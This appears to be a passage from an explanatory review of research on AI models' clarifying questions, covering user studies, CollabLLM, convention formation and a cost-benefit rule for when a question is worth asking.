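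People who had answered questions also spent less time reading the replies, 55 seconds on average compared with 81, and they were quicker even when the reply was correct. On seven-point scales, they rated the assistant higher for understanding what mattered to them (5.4 compared with 4.9) and felt less need to double-check (5.1 compared with 5.7). Their general trust in the assistant was not detectably higher.

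This feeling was partly justified. The replies did follow the participants' preferences, and these participants asked for changes of preference after 11% of replies, compared with 19% in the other group. But the researchers had arranged for the replies to break the stated requirements equally often in both groups. The questions improved the fit with people's preferences, which made it harder to notice that a reply didn't meet their requirements.

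### How a remedy can hide a fault

Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. People may feel that a matter is settled once they have answered a question about it and seen their answer used. Or they may find a paragraph well considered because it matches their own choice, whether or not they were asked a question first. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because everyone who answered a question also got a reply that followed their answer.

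The same thing could happen with the party. The model asks whether the user would prefer a band or a DJ, she chooses a DJ, and the plan includes one, with a 25% reserve added to the fee. Her answer gave no information about what she meant by "conservative". But because she sees her choice in the plan, she considers the music settled and doesn't look closely at the price, where she would have found the misunderstanding.

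Real questions can also prevent errors, but this experiment could not measure that effect because it fixed the number of errors. In the table, 57% of faulty paragraphs got through without questions, compared with 72% after a question about the same matter. By this rough estimate, a question would have to prevent about a fifth of the errors in that matter (1 − 57/72 = 21%) to leave the user no worse off.

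Zheng and colleagues propose three safeguards, none of which they tested:

- The interface could show which parts of a reply follow the user's answers, which requirements the system has checked and which parts rest on assumptions. Marking a whole topic as "covered" might make matters worse.
- The system could check its reply more carefully in the parts it has asked about, since users are likely to check those less.
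- After replying, the assistant could ask the user to compare a particular part of the plan with the requirements.

The system's extra check would catch a two-week delivery, but probably not a word that the model has misread. Asking the user to make the comparison avoids that problem but takes more effort.

The participants had nothing at stake in the lock or the dinner, and they had instructions to compare each reply with the requirements. People might check more carefully when spending their own money, or less carefully without such instructions. The planted errors also broke clear requirements, so the experiment doesn't show how well people notice replies based on a different reading of an ambiguous phrase.

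### Rewarding a reply for what comes later

Because ratings of single replies can favour a confident guess over a question, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a model to consider what happens next. For each possible reply, a simulated user continues the conversation with the model for a few turns. The reply's score is the average value of these continued conversations:

value = success at the task + a model judge's rating of interactivity − a penalty for length

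Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The original model writes it at once and adds steps the user didn't request, such as removing common words. The trained model first asks about the details. A judge scoring only the helpfulness of the immediate reply rated the one with the unrequested steps higher, while the new score was higher for the one that asked questions.

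Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and compared it with the original model, with and without an instruction to ask questions. The table shows results with simulated users for the version that kept learning from new conversations during training.

| Task | Original | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, similarity to a target article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code that passed its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
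| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The abstract reports 18.5% better task performance, but that is a relative gain over the model prompted to ask questions. The absolute gains are about two to four points. On the 200 maths problems, four points is eight problems, which could be chance. Interactivity ratings rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 on the documents, but the training had rewarded those ratings directly, so the task scores are better evidence that the model had identified what the user wanted.

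In a trial with 201 people, each participant wrote a document with one of the three assistants. Those who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original model and took 10.4% less time. These results don't establish that the model understood them better, because people who had answered questions in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues were also more satisfied and faster, yet let more errors through. To find out whether CollabLLM understood people better, Wu and colleagues would have needed a record of what each writer wanted before the conversation began.

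### Learning to use shorthand

Training can also teach models to form the short shared expressions that people develop in matching games. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* uses examples from 2,000 television scripts. When a character refers to something again in fewer words, the model learns to use the shorter phrase instead of repeating the original. For first mentions, it learns to use the longer phrase, because a listener couldn't yet understand the shorter one.

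The researchers tested this with a game in which the model had to describe everyday objects without naming them, and GPT-4o-mini guessed which object it meant. Over six rounds, messages from Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, shrank by 26%, from 42 characters to 31, and those from Llama 3.1 8B shrank by 14%. Without this training, models often wrote longer messages as the game went on. Accuracy rose over the rounds, but only to about the level of the original models. People's messages were shorter still, falling to 17 characters, although that figure leaves out the 35.5% of participants whose wording was least consistent.

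Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, tested a related method with human listeners. In practice games between two models, the speaker wrote four descriptions of each picture, and training favoured the shortest one that led the listener to the right picture. People then played as listeners, choosing from four pictures and learning the right answer after each guess. Over the photograph games, the model's messages became 41% shorter while success rose by 16%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%.

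Rewarding only success made messages 7% longer over the game, though human listeners chose correctly more often than they did when the reward combined success and brevity. Rewarding only brevity made messages shorter but less successful, so a developer who measured only message length could mistake a loss of understanding for the formation of conventions.

When listeners choose the right picture, that is direct evidence that they understood. But in the study by Vaduguru and colleagues, people learned to understand a model's shorthand, whereas in the party planning the model has to understand the user's. The listeners also learned the right answer after every turn, which the party planners do not.

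### Knowing when to interrupt

A model could ask the user fewer questions by interrupting only when meanings may have diverged. Frictive policy optimization, a framework by James Pustejovsky and Nikhil Krishnaswamy, aims to do this. One part of the system decides whether to question, check or challenge something, and another writes the text. The system scores each possible reply by the information it is likely to gain minus its risks, such as leaving an ambiguity or contradiction unresolved.

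*From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry* (Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky, 2026) reports that an earlier system trained in a similar way improved joint reasoning when everyone could see the same scene. The paper extends the framework to the MapTask, where each person has a different map. It tests whether existing models can detect when an interruption might help, but doesn't train a model to interrupt.

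Their test used 200 referring expressions, of which 43 were misunderstood. The speakers recovered from 13 of these misunderstandings within the next five expressions. A model identified which landmark each expression would refer to on each map separately, and the software flagged the expression if the two answers differed. This method flagged all 13 cases with either GPT-5 or the smaller Gemma 4 31B. When the models processed both maps together, GPT-5 flagged 12 and Gemma flagged five.

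This result is less impressive than it sounds because the score doesn't penalize false alarms, so a detector that flagged every phrase would also find all 13. It also excludes the 30 misunderstandings that the speakers did not soon repair, where an interruption would probably have helped most. A chat model also has no copy of the user's "map" to consult.

Zhu and colleagues also found that in 38.9% of the series of references to a duplicated landmark, the pair reached agreement and later lost it, compared with 9.9% when the landmark was the same on both maps. A question at the start of a conversation may therefore not be enough to maintain agreement.

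### Showing what a word is taken to mean

People may also agree on which object they are discussing but have different ideas of what it should be like. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) gives the example of a request to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The user imagines bold shapes and less text, but the AI system produces bright colours and cartoons.

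Their framework describes each party's interpretation as a set of relevant features, preferred values for them, links between them, limits and priorities. For the poster, text density is a feature, "low" is a preferred value, and "readability before novelty" is a priority. In an alignment game, the parties bring out a difference between their interpretations, try to repair it and check the result. The game ends when any remaining difference no longer matters for the task.

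A user can influence the system's interpretation of a request in three ways. She can add facts about the situation ("children will see this from across a hallway"), suggest another way of thinking ("more like a museum than a birthday party") or change the interpretation directly ("use less text"). The system can help by showing its interpretation before it makes the poster. For the party, it might list "firm quotes" and "25% reserve" under "conservative", and the user could delete the reserve before it affected the budget.

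All of this is a proposal. Subramonyam and colleagues apply the framework to problems that users had reported with three existing systems, including one that wrote quiz questions on unimportant parts of a text. They acknowledge that these examples don't show that the suggested moves would work, or even that a difference in concepts caused the problems. They also warn that the displayed interpretation may not reflect the model's internal processing. A user might correct the list, think the matter was settled and overlook a poster that didn't follow it. A trial would therefore need to score the finished posters against what people wanted, as well as ask people whether they felt understood.

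### When a question is worth asking

Questions take time, and needless ones irritate people. One participant in the CollabLLM trial complained that the model told to ask questions "asked me the same questions over and over". A simple rule is to ask when

*p* × *C* > *q*

where *p* is the chance of a misreading, *C* is what it would cost to act on it, and *q* is the cost of the question, including the user's time and annoyance. Suppose that a question costs the party planner the equivalent of 50p.

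| Decision | Chance of misreading | Cost if misread | Expected loss | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying napkins | 20% | £2 | £0.40 | No |
| Paying a deposit on a hall | 20% | £500 | £100 | Yes |

The rule assumes that the question will reveal any misreading. If it reveals only a share *s* of misreadings, its benefit is *p* × *s* × *C*. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a check exposed 90% of misreadings, but asking "do you understand?" exposed only 10%, because the answer was "yes, understood" in the rest. For a decision that could cost £20, the check would save £3.60 on average and "do you understand?" only 40p, which is less than the question costs.

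The experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests adding another cost, because a question can make the user check less. Suppose the hall booking has a 10% chance of containing some other £500 error. If a question about the hall raises the chance that the user misses that error by 15 percentage points, as in the experiment (from 57% to 72%), it adds an expected loss of 0.10 × 0.15 × £500 = £7.50. Asking whether the user would like a garden might save £3 on average, so the question passes the simple rule but fails once this loss is included. The assistant should then either leave the question out or ask it and prompt the user to check the booking afterwards.

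Needless requests for clarification also add to the cost. Wu and colleagues tested CollabLLM on questions that people had labelled as ambiguous or clear. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model, but answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%. If one question in ten were ambiguous, the training would add about 37 useful requests for clarification and 163 needless ones per 1,000 questions. If each request cost 50p, the extra requests would be worthwhile only if each useful one saved more than about £2.70.

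Good questions can take little effort to answer. Participants in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues rated the extra effort of answering two multiple-choice questions at only 2.8 out of 7. But asking more questions doesn't guarantee success. Zhu and colleagues report that in another matching game, where two people had to agree on a dot that both could see, how often pairs asked questions did not predict whether they succeeded.

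The hardest quantity to estimate is *p*, because a model may misread a request without any sign that it has done so, and the RIFTS forecaster did only slightly better than guessing. The harm from a mistake is often easier to estimate. Paying a deposit, deleting a file or sending a message is hard to undo, so asking a question just before such a step can be worthwhile even when a misreading seems unlikely. If a mistake would lose £500 and a question costs 50p, a reliable check is worthwhile when the chance of a misreading is above one in a thousand, before counting any loss from reduced checking.
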